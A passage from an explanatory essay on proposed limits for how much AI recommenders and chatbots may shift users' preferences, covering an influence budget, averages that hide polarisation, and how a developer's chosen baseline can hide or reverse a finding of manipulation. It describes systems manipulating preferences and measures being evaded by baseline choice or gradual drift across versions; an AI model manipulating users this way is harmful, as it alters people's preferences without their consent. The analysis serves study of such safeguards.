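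Oddly, a small but lasting change can also use more of the total budget than a large but brief one, because it uses some at every step. With weekly steps, a 1-point gap that lasts a year uses 52 points, while a 5-point gap that lasts a month uses about 20. A tutor who gave a pupil a lasting love of books would use more of the budget than a feed that gave her a month-long obsession.

The formula also compares averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If a news feed moved half its readers from the centre to the far left and the other half equally far to the right, the average position would stay in the centre and the gap would be zero. Comparing the whole spread of preferences would detect this, and Kanwal and Tran suggest such measures for cases where developers represent preferences as probability distributions.

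The paper presents the framework as a sketch and reports no experiments. It leaves others to decide how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance, how large B and δ_max should be, and which baseline to use, and it says these decisions depend partly on values. A budget that lets a therapy chatbot do its job might be far too generous for a shopping app. The paper suggests stricter requirements for systems with more influence, but a developer would need to estimate a system's influence to know which requirements apply.

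### Who sets the baseline?

Most of these proposals compare what a system does with a baseline, such as doing nothing, recommending at random or leaving preferences as they are today. In practice, the developer would usually choose the baseline, and that choice can reverse the judgment of whether the system is manipulative.

Suppose Bob's video service already shows conspiracy videos by default, and its developers treat that default as the inaction policy. Altered Bob scores each video at +100 and its absence at −100. Removing a single video would lower his total by 200 points, so he would veto the removal. ParetoUD would then require the service to keep showing Bob conspiracy videos at every step, even though his scores are the same as before and the developers have changed only which policy counts as inaction.

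Carroll and colleagues say that developers should be especially cautious where inaction is hardest to define. But even when inaction is clearly defined, it isn't necessarily a good standard. A man who gambles every night may gamble more next year if he gets no help. Compared with that baseline, a system that helps him stop has a large influence on him, while one that does nothing has none. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem for addiction, discrimination and violence.

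Finding out what a person would be like without a system is also difficult when everyone around her uses it. A platform could give one teenager random recommendations for a year, but her friends would still talk about what their own feeds had shown them, so the recommender would still affect her preferences, though less directly. Withdrawing the recommender from her whole school would give a better comparison, but it would involve many more people in the experiment.

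A company could also use the previous version of its own product as the baseline, since it has plenty of data on it. Each new version might then stay within a strict limit. But if each version moved users one point in the same direction, ten versions would move them ten points, and no single comparison would show the total. An outside body could require the company to keep the original version as the baseline, but after ten years someone would have to estimate how the current users would have developed on a service that none of them had used for a decade.
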